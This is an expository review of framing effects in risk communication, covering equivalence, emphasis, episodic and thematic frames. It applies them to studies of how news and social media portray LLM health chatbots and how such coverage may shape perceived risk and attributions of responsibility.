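# Framing effects in risk communication: how episodic, favourable coverage of a technology shapes perceived risk, and how to correct it

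## Framing, perceived risk and what it means to understate a risk

Framing means presenting a subject so that some of its aspects stand out more than others. Two surgeons frame the same operation differently when one cites 90% survival and the other 10% mortality. Two newspapers frame a new drug differently when one covers it as a medical advance and the other as a cost to the health service. Psychologists, sociologists and political scientists have studied framing for decades. Risk communication researchers, who study how people learn about hazards, use that work to explain why an audience may overestimate or underestimate a hazard.

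Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made this question a practical one in health. People ask chatbots about symptoms and medicines, and some turn to them for emotional support. The chatbots are often useful, but they also give wrong answers confidently. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 21,773 news articles, press releases, videos and posts about LLMs in health from December 2022 to December 2024. They found that the coverage was generally positive and focused more often on single cases than on the wider picture. To determine whether such coverage leads people to think the tools are safer than they are, we need to separate several ideas that are often grouped together as "framing".

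### Two traditions with one name

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, lists seven definitions of framing from seven sets of scholars. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, trace the concept to two largely unrelated lines of work, one in psychology and one in sociology, and much of the confusion about its meaning comes from this history.

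Psychological research on framing begins with an experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, while the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain option. The expected number of survivors was 200 for both programmes in both versions.

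Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life saved or lost changes how the outcome feels by less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, so people avoid the gamble. In symbols, v(200) > ⅓·v(600), where v is subjective value. With losses, the same effect makes 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, so people prefer to gamble. The theory also adjusts the probabilities, which strengthens both tendencies. Stating the same fact in different but logically equivalent ways is called equivalence framing.

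The sociological approach to framing starts from how people make sense of everyday life. *Power to the frame* traces it to a 1955 essay by Gregory Bateson, who held that statements have meaning only within a frame of context and style. Erving Goffman developed the idea in *Frame Analysis* (1974), and news researchers then used it to analyse texts. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them salient, so as to promote a view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it or what to do about it. His example is the cold war frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars abroad as a problem, communist rebels as the cause and American support for the other side as the remedy. This is usually called emphasis framing, which means stressing different facts or considerations about the same subject. One story about a health chatbot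 may focus on waiting times and another on privacy, and both may be accurate.

A result from one tradition does not carry over to the other, partly because emphasis framing changes what the audience learns. Readers who come away from the privacy story more worried may simply have met a good argument for worry. For this reason, Cacciatore and colleagues object that emphasis studies mix framing with ordinary persuasion, and they would reserve the word "framing" for equivalence framing. The two kinds of framing also differ in whether a change of opinion is inconsistent. Someone who backs a policy at "95% employment" and opposes it at "5% unemployment" is being inconsistent. Druckman points out that someone can support a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and oppose it once public safety comes up without being inconsistent, because public safety is a new consideration.

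The two effects also appear to arise differently. Many equivalence effects come from quick, automatic reactions to positive or negative wording and are easily weakened. When Druckman repeated the disease problem, 68% chose the certain option under the "saved" wording and 24% under the "die" wording. When he relabelled the certain option as the programme of the respondent's own political party, and the gamble as the other party's, the gap narrowed to 74% versus 59%. For emphasis framing, he cites experiments by Thomas Nelson, Zoe Oxley and colleagues in which people consciously weighed the considerations a frame raised, and work by others in which people rejected frames that clashed with their existing views.

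The disease problem doesn't measure perceived risk, because participants see the exact probabilities and choose between options without estimating a risk themselves. It can show that wording changes which gamble people accept, but not that a newspaper story changes how dangerous they think a chatbot is.

*Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (McLeod, Choung and colleagues, 2022), a review of framing experiments, draws a less firm line between equivalence and emphasis framing. It cites the objection that even the disease options are not fully equivalent, since "200 people will be saved" doesn't state what happens to the other 400. It also defends emphasis experiments on the grounds that journalists who choose different frames naturally gather different facts, so holding every fact constant may weaken a frame considerably. This defence is reasonable for news coverage, because real stories about health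 chatbots seldom differ in wording alone. However, such experiments rarely show which element of a story caused the effect.

### Episodic or thematic, favourable or unfavourable

Of the frames studied in news research, the episodic and the thematic matter most for coverage of new technology. The distinction comes from the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, whose 1991 book *Is Anyone Responsible?* dealt with television news. An episodic frame builds coverage on a particular person, event or case. A thematic frame sets an issue in its general context, such as trends, causes or policy. Iyengar later wrote that it "usually takes the form of in-depth background" (quoted in Springer and Harwood, 2023). FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) compares the two to a telephoto and a wide-angle lens. Iyengar was interested in how people attribute responsibility, meaning how they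 judge who caused a problem or ought to solve it. His *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues* (1996) links episodic television news to blame for private individuals over government.

These definitions do not refer to tone, which is how favourable or unfavourable the language of a text is. Tone varies separately, as four versions of an invented story show.

| | Favourable tone | Unfavourable tone |
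|---|---|---|
| **Episodic** | Ruth, 61, asked a chatbot whether her new painkiller was safe with her blood-pressure tablets. Within seconds it gave her a clear and helpful warning, and her pharmacist gladly changed the painkiller. | Ruth, 61, resorted to asking a chatbot whether her new painkiller was safe with her blood-pressure tablets. Within seconds it gave her a blunt and frightening warning, and her pharmacist wearily changed the painkiller. |
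| **Thematic** | In a test across ten pharmacies, chatbots agreed with pharmacists on 920 of 1,000 questions about combining medicines and disagreed on 80, an impressive result for so young a technology. | In a test across ten pharmacies, chatbots agreed with pharmacists on 920 of 1,000 questions about combining medicines and disagreed on 80, a worrying result for a technology already in so many homes. |

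Each row describes the same events and figures in different evaluative words. Moving down a column keeps the attitude but shifts the story from one woman to a general pattern. Ruth is an exemplar, a single case that stands for a larger phenomenon. The 80 disagreements in 1,000 are a base rate, which is how often something happens in the whole group. A thematic story need not include a base rate, since it could be about regulation and contain no numbers. An experiment that compares a case with a statistic therefore tests something narrower than the difference between episodic and thematic framing.

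The same example can illustrate the other two kinds of framing. An editor would be using equivalence framing if they shortened the lower row to "agreed on 920 of 1,000" in one edition and "disagreed on 80 of 1,000" in another. They would be using emphasis framing if they left out the disagreements and reported how much time the pharmacists saved.

Terminology can hide these differences. "Positive framing" may mean gain wording, approving language or a happy ending, and some scholars use "valence frames" as another name for equivalence frames. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, makes evaluation a separate category in her scheme for news about technologies such as generative AI. She concedes that it overlaps with the other categories, since a reporter who calls a headset comfortable is both describing and praising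 it. Zhou and colleagues scored tone with a word-counting program on a scale from 0 (very negative) through 50 (neutral) to 100 (very positive), and used a separate classifier to label items episodic, thematic, both or neither. Of their five channels, news had the largest share of episodic items and the least positive tone, so episodic framing and positive tone do not always occur together. One weakness of the tone score here is that a program that counts emotional words will register distress about an illness as readily as doubt about the chatbot.

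### Three things that "understates the risk" can mean

Perceived risk is how likely and how serious a person judges a harm to be. Someone may expect a chatbot to make frequent errors but consider them trivial. Researchers may use a questionnaire to ask for a rating, from "not at all risky" to "very risky", or for a numerical estimate, such as how many out of 100 chatbot answers about medicines would contain a dangerous mistake. Only the numerical estimate can be compared with a measured error rate.

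A critic who complains that coverage understates the risk of a technology may have any of three failures in mind.

Omission is a fault in the text, which leaves out known harms. To show it, a researcher needs a list of harms that does not depend on the texts and a reliable way of coding them. Zhou and colleagues took their list from earlier focus groups with health professionals and people who had looked for health information. It covers risks to individuals, human-centred care, the information ecosystem and the accountability of technology. They had an LLM mark whether each kind of risk was present, and on a sample of 100 items its labels matched human ones with an F1 score of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. Every text omits something, so the researcher must also judge which harms a text of a given length and purpose ought to mention, and counting omissions cannot settle that. In Zhou and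 colleagues' collection, the median news article ran to 898 words and the median TikTok transcript to 228.

An audience underestimates a risk when its estimate falls below the measured level. To show this, a researcher needs two figures in the same unit, people's estimate and the actual rate of harm, for the same kind of tool, task and user. To show that coverage caused the error, the researcher must also assign people at random to different stories and compare their estimates afterwards. The measured rate is still needed to tell whether those estimates are too low. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 8 answers out of 100. Readers of a neutral story guess 20, and readers of a favourable story guess 12. The favourable story has lowered perceived risk and brought its readers closer to the truth. If the guesses had been 6 and 3 instead, the favourable story would have made an existing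 underestimate worse.

Over-reliance is behaviour: people rely on a technology more than its reliability warrants. Attitude questions are therefore weak evidence of it. Researchers have to know how reliable the tool is and observe what people do with its right and wrong answers, such as whether they follow bad advice, skip a check or put off seeing a doctor. Whether reliance is excessive also depends on the alternatives. Following a chatbot's advice without checking is a poor choice when there is a pharmacist across the street, but more defensible when the only other option is to guess. Researchers call the match between a person's perceived risk or reliance and the technology's measured reliability calibration. Underestimation and over-reliance are failures of calibration, but omission is not, because it describes a text, which has no beliefs to calibrate.

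Leaving a risk out of a text does not guarantee that readers will underestimate it or act less cautiously. Entman argues that salience depends on both the text and the reader's existing ideas, so finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences anyone. A reader who has caught a chatbot in an error can remember that it makes mistakes even when an article doesn't mention them. Another may read a full list of harms and still conclude that they almost never happen. People's behaviour may also not match their beliefs about the risk. Someone with an accurate idea of the error rate may still follow a chatbot's advice because it is free and available at midnight, and someone who badly underestimates the risk may never use one.

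### Effect sizes and meta-analysis

Researchers report how much a story changes people's answers as an effect size, which makes studies with different scales comparable. The measure d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. If one group rates a risk at 50 out of 100, another at 46, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 0.2. The correlation r runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things vary together. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so a d of 0.2 corresponds to an r of about 0.1. Researchers conventionally call both values small. A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes of many studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average can hide disagreement among the studies, and it is too high if researchers leave null results unpublished.

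McLeod and colleagues describe framing effects as usually small, especially on attitudes and behaviour, and often short-lived after a single message. They cite a meta-analysis that found similar effect sizes for equivalence and emphasis framing, but results for one type may not apply to the other, since equal averages can come from different causes. Repeated exposure to similar stories may have a larger effect, though they acknowledge that researchers still largely assume this. The disease problem is not typical, since its 50-point swing corresponds to an r of about 0.5, and Druckman notes that it is among the strongest framing effects on record. Neither d nor r includes the measured risk, so even a large effect doesn't show whether readers overestimated or underestimated that risk.

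## What public coverage of LLM health tools says

Framing can affect what people believe about health chatbots only if the frames appear in the stories, videos and posts they see. Zhou and colleagues give the most wide-ranging account of this coverage, which they describe as generally positive and episodic. That description fits TikTok well but fits news only partly. Most news articles were episodic, but their average tone was neutral and most mentioned a risk.

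### The five channels

To build their collection, Zhou and colleagues searched for English-language items with at least one term for LLMs, such as "ChatGPT", and at least one for health, such as "drug" or "tingling". The search returned 62,783 items, some of which had nothing to do with medicine. They then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to select the items that discussed using LLMs for health, which left 21,773. On a sample of 100 items, its selections closely matched human ones (F1 score of 0.9).

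The news articles came from US national and local outlets that the site Media Bias/Fact Check rates as reliable or of mixed reliability. The press releases came from EurekAlert, a service through which universities, medical centres and government agencies announce research. The researchers transcribed the speech in YouTube and TikTok videos and ignored the pictures. They included original Reddit posts but not replies.

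| Channel | Items | Median length in words | Tone compared with news (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 898 | – |
| Research press releases | 634 | 742 | 0.46 more positive |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 3,228 | 0.96 more positive |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 228 | 0.66 more positive |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 297 | 0.12 more positive |

Reddit supplied 55% of the items, so a single figure for the whole collection would mostly describe Reddit. Zhou and colleagues avoid this by reporting most results by channel. However, they count items, not viewers, so a video that reached millions has the same weight as one that reached a dozen. They also leave out Reddit replies, which may make the site look less critical than it is, because an enthusiastic post with fifty objections beneath it is counted only as an enthusiastic post. The TikTok data stop in August 2024, four months before the rest, because of a fault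 in the company's data service.

### Tone

Zhou and colleagues scored tone with a word-counting program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count. YouTube and TikTok had the highest scores, and news had the lowest, averaging near the neutral midpoint. The gap between YouTube and news was large, at almost one standard deviation. Reddit averaged only slightly above news, but its scores varied the most. Across the collection, the median score rose over the two years, with some fluctuations.

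General cheerfulness can raise a score based on word counts, just as distress about an illness can lower it, even when neither reflects an opinion of the chatbot. A YouTube presenter who says they are thrilled to welcome viewers back raises the score before mentioning a chatbot. Zhou and colleagues suggest that news is more neutral because journalists try to balance opportunities against risks. That may be true, but news also deals more with diagnosis and disease, and word counts can't separate the two explanations.

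Evidence other than word counts also suggests that social media were favourable. For *Global Sentiment Toward Health AI at the Dawn of the ChatGPT Era*, Wass, Wu and colleagues collected English-language posts about AI and health on X (formerly Twitter) from January to early December 2023. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to classify each post as positive, neutral or negative towards AI. Of 386,287 posts, 65.3% were positive, 25.3% neutral and 9.5% negative. Because the model classified attitudes towards AI, a post should not count as negative just because its subject is sad.

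The model's judgements matched human ones only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.71 on 150 test posts. The collection also included company marketing and probably some posts from automated accounts, so it shows what was in circulation better than what ordinary users thought. Of the posts that addressed usefulness, 92.4% were favourable, but a third of the posts about privacy treated health AI as a threat to it.

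Only small studies have directly judged the attitude of news about LLMs. Xu and Wang (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence in healthcare from the perspective of digital media*, gathered news articles on ChatGPT in healthcare from its release in November 2022 to April 2023. Of the 17 that discussed the effects of using it, they judged 15 "positive and prudent" and two negative. They included only articles from experts or professional institutions, which may have made caution more common. Their label is an awkward measure of tone because it combines approval with caution, but many writers do welcome a tool and warn about it in the same article. A single scale from negative to positive puts such an article in the middle, next to one that expresses no opinion.

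How confident a text sounds may affect perceived risk more than how cheerful it sounds. Zhou and colleagues found that speakers on YouTube and TikTok used more words of certainty, such as "definitely", and fewer tentative ones, such as "perhaps". One video included the phrase "the doctors you can always trust". A presenter can be cheerful and still tell viewers that a chatbot makes mistakes, but promising that it is always trustworthy denies this.

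### Episodic and thematic frames

To label frames, Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier on 4,500 social media posts about immigration that other researchers had labelled by hand. They then tested it on 100 items from their own collection. Human coders agreed with 80% of the classifier's labels (a precision of 0.80), and the classifier gave 75% of the labels that the coders gave (a recall of 0.75). The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.78.

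That is a respectable result for a classifier moved to a new subject, but 100 items are too few to show whether it made more mistakes on rambling video transcripts than on news articles. Immigration posts may also have been imperfect training data. The researchers used the same posts to build a companion classifier that sorted items by policy theme. It found a health and safety theme in 54.3% of press releases and only 19.8% of YouTube videos, although every item had passed a filter for health content. Either the classifier missed many discussions of health, or many items were mainly about something else. If so, that other subject was probably business, since 42.4% of news articles had an economic theme.

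The table gives the main shares for frames, risks and explanations of how LLMs work.

| Content | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Episodic frame | News 74.9%, TikTok 61.9% |
| Thematic frame | News 31.5%, TikTok 7.1% |
| Risks to the information ecosystem | News 78.9% |
| Risks to individuals | News 61.5%, YouTube 58.8% |
| Risks to human-centred care | Reddit 6.1%, TikTok 3.3% |
| Explanation of how LLMs generate text | YouTube 29.3%, news and press releases about 3%, Reddit 0.9%, TikTok 0.2% |

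Episodic frames were more common than thematic ones in every channel, so this half of the summary is correct, but news had the largest share of both. The two shares add up to 106.4% in news, so at least 6.4% of articles carried both labels. On TikTok they add up to 69.0%, so at least 31% of videos carried neither. TikTok was far more skewed towards episodic frames, with 8.7 episodic items for each thematic one, compared with 2.4 in news. Someone who followed the subject only on TikTok would seldom see any wider context, while almost one in three news articles included some.

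Human coders found a similar balance in newspapers published before chatbots arrived. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, examined 399 articles about AI of all kinds, published in five US newspapers between 2009 and September 2018. They judged 61.2% episodic, 26.8% thematic and 12.0% a mixture. This makes it less likely that the classifier created the pattern in Zhou and colleagues' news articles, and suggests that the pattern has little to do with LLMs. Newspapers mostly report events, such as product launches and newly published studies.

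### Mentions of risk

Episodic news articles do not seem to leave out harms as a general rule, although it is plausible to worry that a story about one case would. Of the news articles, 74.9% were episodic and 78.9% mentioned a risk to the information ecosystem. Those shares exceed 100% by 53.8 points, so at least 53.8% of articles did both. This means that at least about 72% of the episodic articles mentioned such a risk.

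This calculation assumes the labels are right. GPT-4o-mini, which marked the risks, had an average precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.80 against human coders. If those averages applied to this category, the model marked about 10% more risks than the coders would have. Correcting for that would lower the minimum from 72% to a little over 60%, and errors in the frame labels could move it further. Most episodic news articles would still have mentioned a risk. We can't tell from these figures whether thematic articles did so even more often.

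Chuan and colleagues' results show how episodic stories could still be linked to missing harms. In the newspapers they studied, articles on business and the economy were more likely than others to be episodic, and also more likely to mention only benefits. Of the 143 business articles, 51 discussed benefits alone, compared with about 34 expected if topic made no difference. Articles about policy or about AI as a threat tended to be thematic, and no article mainly about threats discussed benefits alone. The researchers compared topics with frames and topics with risks, but did not compare frames with risks directly. Their findings are consistent with topic mattering more than form. A story about a company's new product may omit harms because the company supplied the information, and it may be episodic because a launch is a single event.

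The high share of news articles that mentioned a risk offers limited reassurance, because the categories are broad. "Risks to individuals" covered over-reliance on AI for decisions, but also effects on employment and the loss of professional skills. An article that warned only about job losses would count, although it would not help readers judge whether to trust a chatbot's advice on a medicine. Most of the content on information risks dealt with incidents of fake or incorrect information. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they gave every mention equal weight, so a clause in the last paragraph counted as much as a long investigation, and a vague warning counted as much as an error rate.

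Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found a comparable imbalance with a different list of risks. They studied English-language news about AI in general from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. News outlets tended to emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks and paid less attention to risks from human–computer interaction, which include over-reliance. For someone deciding whether to act on a chatbot's answer, a warning about over-reliance is more useful than one about socioeconomic or environmental risks.

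Of the channels Zhou and colleagues studied, TikTok and Reddit were the least likely to mention risks. Length explains some of this, since a short video or post has less room for a warning than a news article, but a warning may take only one sentence. The omission is more serious because therapeutic mental health support was the most common health use on both sites, appearing in 26.5% of TikTok videos and 30.6% of Reddit posts. Emotional care and companionship, a separate category, appeared in 22.7% and 21.3%. Yet very few items on either site mentioned risks to human-centred care, which include harm to people's relationships and support networks. News and press releases mentioned risks more often but concentrated on clinical uses such as diagnosis. People interested in using a chatbot for emotional support were therefore likely to find most of the discussion on the sites with the fewest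 warnings.

Explanations of how LLMs work were even rarer outside YouTube. YouTube had more of them, probably because it carries long tutorials and lectures. An LLM composes an answer from learned probabilities instead of looking it up, so it can produce a fluent statement that has no source. Zhou and colleagues argue that people who don't know this will judge chatbots by the standards they use for search engines, and that explaining where errors come from matters as much as saying that they occur. Their argument is reasonable, but an analysis of texts can't show whether such explanations help readers judge the risk more accurately.

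Across the collection as a whole, mentions of all four kinds of risk also increased over time, even as the median tone became more positive. On TikTok, however, mentions of risks to individuals decreased.

### Medical AI in the news before ChatGPT

Earlier studies of medical AI found news coverage much more one-sided than Zhou and colleagues did. Samuel, Diedericks and Derrick (2020), in *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI*, examined 90 British and Canadian newspaper articles about AI in health research and care from July 2018 to July 2019. They classed 78 (86.7%) as positive, eight as balanced and four as negative. They counted an article as positive if it described benefits and omitted or only briefly mentioned possible harms or technical challenges, so even a soberly worded article could be positive.

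Samuel and colleagues also found that in 50 of the 90 articles, journalists wrote about AI in the present or future tense without qualifications such as "possibly" or "could". Several newspapers reported a system for detecting dementia with little or no discussion of the study's small sample. The researchers had interviewed 18 scientists who used AI in population health, and many of them had complained about exaggerated coverage that either promised miracles or predicted that machines would replace doctors. The articles contained much more evidence of the first kind of exaggeration than the second. Samuel and colleagues concluded that the scientists were probably thinking of news about AI in general. If so, studies of all AI coverage may not describe health coverage accurately.

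*Reporting of screening and diagnostic AI rarely acknowledges ethical, legal, and social implications* (Frost and Carter, 2020) reported an even sharper contrast in 136 items on AI for screening and diagnosis, published between April 2019 and March 2020. All but one mentioned benefits, but only nine (6.6%) mentioned ethical, legal or social implications. Writers typically described current methods of diagnosis as slow and subjective, and AI as quick and objective. About a fifth of the items were press releases, blog posts or magazine articles. Press releases are partly promotional, so including them may have made the coverage look more favourable than journalism alone.

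Frost and Carter's 6.6% cannot be compared directly with the 78.9% of news articles on LLMs that mentioned an information risk, because the two figures measure different things. Frost and Carter asked human coders about ethical, legal and social implications, while Zhou and colleagues had a model look for a wide range of information problems. The technologies, countries and mix of publications also differed. Some of the gap may still reflect reporters becoming more alert to harm, since people could try ChatGPT for themselves and catch its mistakes, which was impossible with software for reading hospital scans. To establish a trend, someone would have to apply one set of definitions to both periods.

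Bunz and Braghieri (2022), in *The AI doctor will see you now*, cite a 1984 *Wall Street Journal* article about Puff, a computer program for diagnosing lung conditions. The specialist who designed it told the newspaper that he was "more likely than Puff to make a human error". They collected 365 articles on AI and medicine from the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Daily Telegraph* and the *Guardian*, published from 1980 to October 2019. They analysed only eleven from before 2015, so their account of the earlier decades relies on examples and doesn't measure a trend.

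Bunz and Braghieri coded 171 articles from 2015 to 2019 and found that 38% showed AI replacing doctors, outperforming doctors or acting as a person. The share was 49% in the *Wall Street Journal* and 29% in the *Guardian*. They argue that describing a machine as better than a doctor puts it beyond criticism, but they did not test whether it has this effect on readers. A report that a program outperformed doctors may also accurately describe a trial. Showing that the report understates the risk would require comparing it with the trial's results.

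Zhou and colleagues also looked for human-like descriptions, and found them less common than the earlier study might suggest. They used a language model to estimate whether a human or non-human pronoun would fit better wherever a text named an LLM. In all five channels, most references suited a non-human pronoun. TikTok and Reddit had the widest range, with a few descriptions such as "ChatGPT knows what's up in my mind". The two studies are hard to compare because Bunz and Braghieri counted articles containing a human-like description, while Zhou and colleagues averaged over sentences.

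### Coverage since 2024

Wass and colleagues published in 2026, but their collection ends in December 2023. Allaham and colleagues' collection ends in October 2024, and Zhou and colleagues' ends in December 2024. These studies therefore can't show how later reports of serious harm changed the coverage. Zhou and colleagues cite several such reports from 2025 to explain why their subject matters. One, from the website Futurism, was headlined "Man Falls Into AI Psychosis, Kills His Mother and Himself". "AI psychosis" is an informal name for delusions that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Another, by Kashmir Hill in the *New York Times*, described people whose conversations with chatbots had sent them "spiraling".

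These stories are as episodic as any account of a chatbot that saved someone's life, but their tone is negative. If they now make up a large part of the coverage, it may still be episodic but no longer positive. A few headlines can't establish that, especially when researchers selected them because they were alarming. State laws may also have given journalists more reason to write thematic stories about policy, as well as stories about individual victims. Zhou and colleagues note that Illinois has prohibited AI from acting as a therapist and that New York requires AI tools to refer people at risk of suicide or self-harm to crisis centres.

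Three news items from 2026 show that critical coverage of AI answers to everyday health questions exists, though not how common it is. The *Irish Times* introduced Houston's (2026) column, *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?*, with the finding that a fifth of the answers from five chatbots in a test were "highly problematic". The summary of Weaver's (2026) story for a US television station, *Here's how often AI 'doctors' get things wrong, according to human experts*, describes AI as "changing the game for online medical advice" and passes on researchers' advice to be cautious. In *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, for CBS News, Gounder (2026) asked the US government's chatbot 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other subjects, and reported what it got right and wrong.

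These items would be hard to code with the measures used so far. Weaver combines a headline about errors with an enthusiastic summary, so a single tone score would hide the difference between them. Houston's column could count as episodic because it covers one test, but it also tells readers how often the chatbots failed. Gounder describes one doctor's experience with one product, but 37 questions give readers more evidence than a single anecdote. For perceived risk, it would be more informative to record whether an item states an error rate, what kind of harm it describes and how prominently it does so.

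Anyone who extends the measurements to 2025 and 2026 will also have to measure coverage of each use of chatbots separately. Reports of suicides contain many negative words, so a modest number of them could sharply lower the average tone even if articles about diagnosis or medicines remained as favourable as before. Health coverage as a whole would then seem to have become more negative about chatbots, when only the coverage of emotional support had changed.

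## Episodic and thematic stories: whom audiences hold responsible

Episodic stories outnumber thematic ones in every channel that Zhou and colleagues studied. In the best-known theory of how episodic stories affect audiences, Iyengar predicts that a story about one person leads viewers to hold that person responsible for a problem, and so to see less need for a public remedy.

### Iyengar's account

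Suppose a television programme reports on a man who took a double dose of a medicine after misreading a chatbot's answer. Viewers look for a cause in what the report shows them, which is mostly what the man typed, how he read the reply and why he didn't ring a pharmacist. These personal causes come to mind more easily than the developer's testing or the lack of any rule about medical answers. Viewers therefore blame the man, and so see less reason for a law requiring developers to test their products. A thematic report on the same kind of error, with figures from several hospitals and an account of the regulations, should push viewers towards blaming institutions.

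Each step can fail independently of the others. A viewer may think of the man's carelessness first and still decide that the developer is more at fault. Another may blame the man entirely and still want the law, because it could protect careless people from themselves. Responsibility for causing a problem and responsibility for solving it are different judgements, and Iyengar's theory holds only if they change together.

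Iyengar argued in 1996 that episodic news obscures the connection between a problem and what political leaders have done or failed to do about it.

### The television experiments

In *Television News and Citizens' Explanations of National Affairs*, Iyengar (1987) tested the theory on people watching the news. According to reading notes posted on the blog pol251 in 2008, participants watched seven stories, one of which Iyengar had manipulated, and then answered open-ended questions. For unemployment, one version dealt with the high national rate and another with a single unemployed person. Open-ended questions suit this purpose because they don't suggest an answer, whereas asking participants to rate "the government's responsibility" reminds them of the government, whatever the story was about.

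People who saw poverty presented as a general condition tended to hold society responsible, while those who saw a particular poor person tended to hold the individual responsible. The effect of a story about one person also depended partly on that person's race. Iyengar found something similar in the 1986 General Social Survey, a large American opinion survey, where how much public assistance people thought a poor family should get depended on how the family was described.

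Iyengar also reports that people's explanations of national problems independently affected how they rated the president's performance. Participants who saw the story about an unemployed individual supported President Reagan more than those who saw the story about the national unemployment rate. *Is Anyone Responsible?* extended the work to crime, terrorism, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret American arms sales to Iran.

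Researchers dispute how strong the results were. Springer and Harwood (2014), in *The Influence of Episodic and Thematic Frames on Policy and Group Attitudes*, write that the findings on crime, poverty and unemployment ran in the predicted direction but failed to reach statistical significance, so chance could plausibly have produced them. Iyengar, in his own summary, writes that framing "significantly influenced" people's explanations. Later researchers also described the results as inconsistent. Some variation between issues would be unsurprising, because viewers in the middle of a recession already have an explanation for unemployment, and one worker's story may do little to change it.

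Springer and Harwood add that Iyengar never tested whether episodic stories change policy opinions *by* changing whom people blame, which their own experiment did test. They analysed the answers of 197 students aged 18 to 27. Most had read an article in favour of abolishing Social Security, the American government's benefit programme for older people, while a control group had read about bees. The thematic version of the article used statistics and a chart. One episodic version featured a 73-year-old chief executive who was retiring by choice, and the other featured a 65-year-old with a high-school education whose memory problems were forcing him out of work. Both retirees wanted the programme abolished. All three versions contained the same background facts and the same number of arguments.

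The table shows the average answers on scales from 1 to 5.

| Article | Support for Social Security | Responsibility of individuals | Responsibility of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired chief executive | 3.58 | 4.12 | 3.08 |
| Retiree with memory problems | 3.48 | 3.87 | 3.43 |
| Thematic | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Bees (control) | 3.74 | 3.96 | 3.39 |

Both personal stories reduced support for Social Security compared with the thematic article, as Iyengar's theory predicts. Blame explains only part of this. For the chief executive's story, about 24% of the effect came through holding individuals responsible and about 19% through holding the government less responsible. For the other retiree's story, neither route was statistically significant, even though support was at least as low, so something else must have influenced those readers. Springer and Harwood suggest that students resist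 abolition because they assume older people need and want the programme, and that hearing an older person oppose it weakens this assumption.

Readers of the chief executive's story did not hold individuals significantly more responsible than the control group, who had read about bees. Readers of the thematic article held individuals least responsible, so much of the gap between the two frames may have come from the statistics drawing attention away from individuals rather than from the personal story.

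### Responsibility in health news

Health researchers have often used Iyengar's distinction, but more to describe news coverage than to test the effects of that coverage. In *A Systematic Review of Responsibility Frames and Their Effects*, Temmann, Wiedicke and colleagues (2021) found 68 studies published between 2004 and 2019, of which 56 analysed media content and 12 were experiments.

In 29 of the 56 content analyses, the media mostly held individuals responsible for causing or solving a health problem. In eight, they mostly held society responsible, and 15 had mixed results. Obesity, the subject of 24 of the 68 studies, accounts for some of the emphasis on individuals. Coverage tended to emphasise society when the risk had a specific source outside the person, such as sugar, trans fats, tanning beds or gambling. A chatbot is a product with a maker, so journalists may find it easier to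 trace a harmful answer to a company than to trace obesity to one. Coverage of LLMs may therefore not distribute blame in the way that coverage of body weight does.

Six of the experiments measured whom people held responsible, with conflicting results. Coleman, Thorson and Wilkins (2011) gave people stories about obesity, diabetes, immigrant health and smoking, and found that emphasising society had no significant effect on whom they held responsible. Sun and colleagues (2016) found that an article emphasising society made people more likely to hold society responsible for obesity, while one emphasising individuals had no effect. Two other experiments found what Iyengar would have expected.

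By contrast, Major (2018) found that people who read episodic stories about depression attributed more of the cause to society. Each story focused on an individual with depression but also presented insurance as a societal solution. Temmann and colleagues point out that a story can identify one sufferer and still place responsibility for the problem elsewhere.

Results for policy support were more consistent. In the experiment by Coleman and colleagues, information about social causes increased support for health policies but did not change attributions. In two experiments by Barry, Brescoll and Gollust (2013), news stories focusing on an individual obese child lowered support for policies against childhood obesity. Temmann and colleagues call the evidence on policy support robust. That seems too strong for five experiments, at least two of them from the same team, although the results mostly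 agree.

Policy support shifts more reliably than blame, which is odd because changes in blame are supposed to drive changes in policy support. The questions about blame may have been too crude. Coleman and colleagues, like Sun and colleagues, suspected that their articles were too weak to change readers' existing beliefs about causes, but none of the experiments measured those prior beliefs. Readers may also treat information about social causes as a direct argument for a policy. For example, someone who learns that a neighbourhood has no shop selling fresh food may support a subsidy for one without changing their mind about who is to blame for obesity.

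An experiment on diabetes by Gollust, Lantz and Ubel (2010) suggests that the contrast between individuals and society may also be the wrong one. Articles that attributed the disease to people's choices increased negative stereotypes of diabetics. Articles that attributed it to social conditions increased support for research spending, but so did articles that attributed it to genes. Genes belong to the individual but, like social conditions, are outside the patient's control. If control also matters in stories about chatbots, readers' judgments will depend on whether a story shows that the user could have spotted the error. A reader who learns that the false answer was fluent and contained no sign of doubt has less reason to blame the person who believed it.

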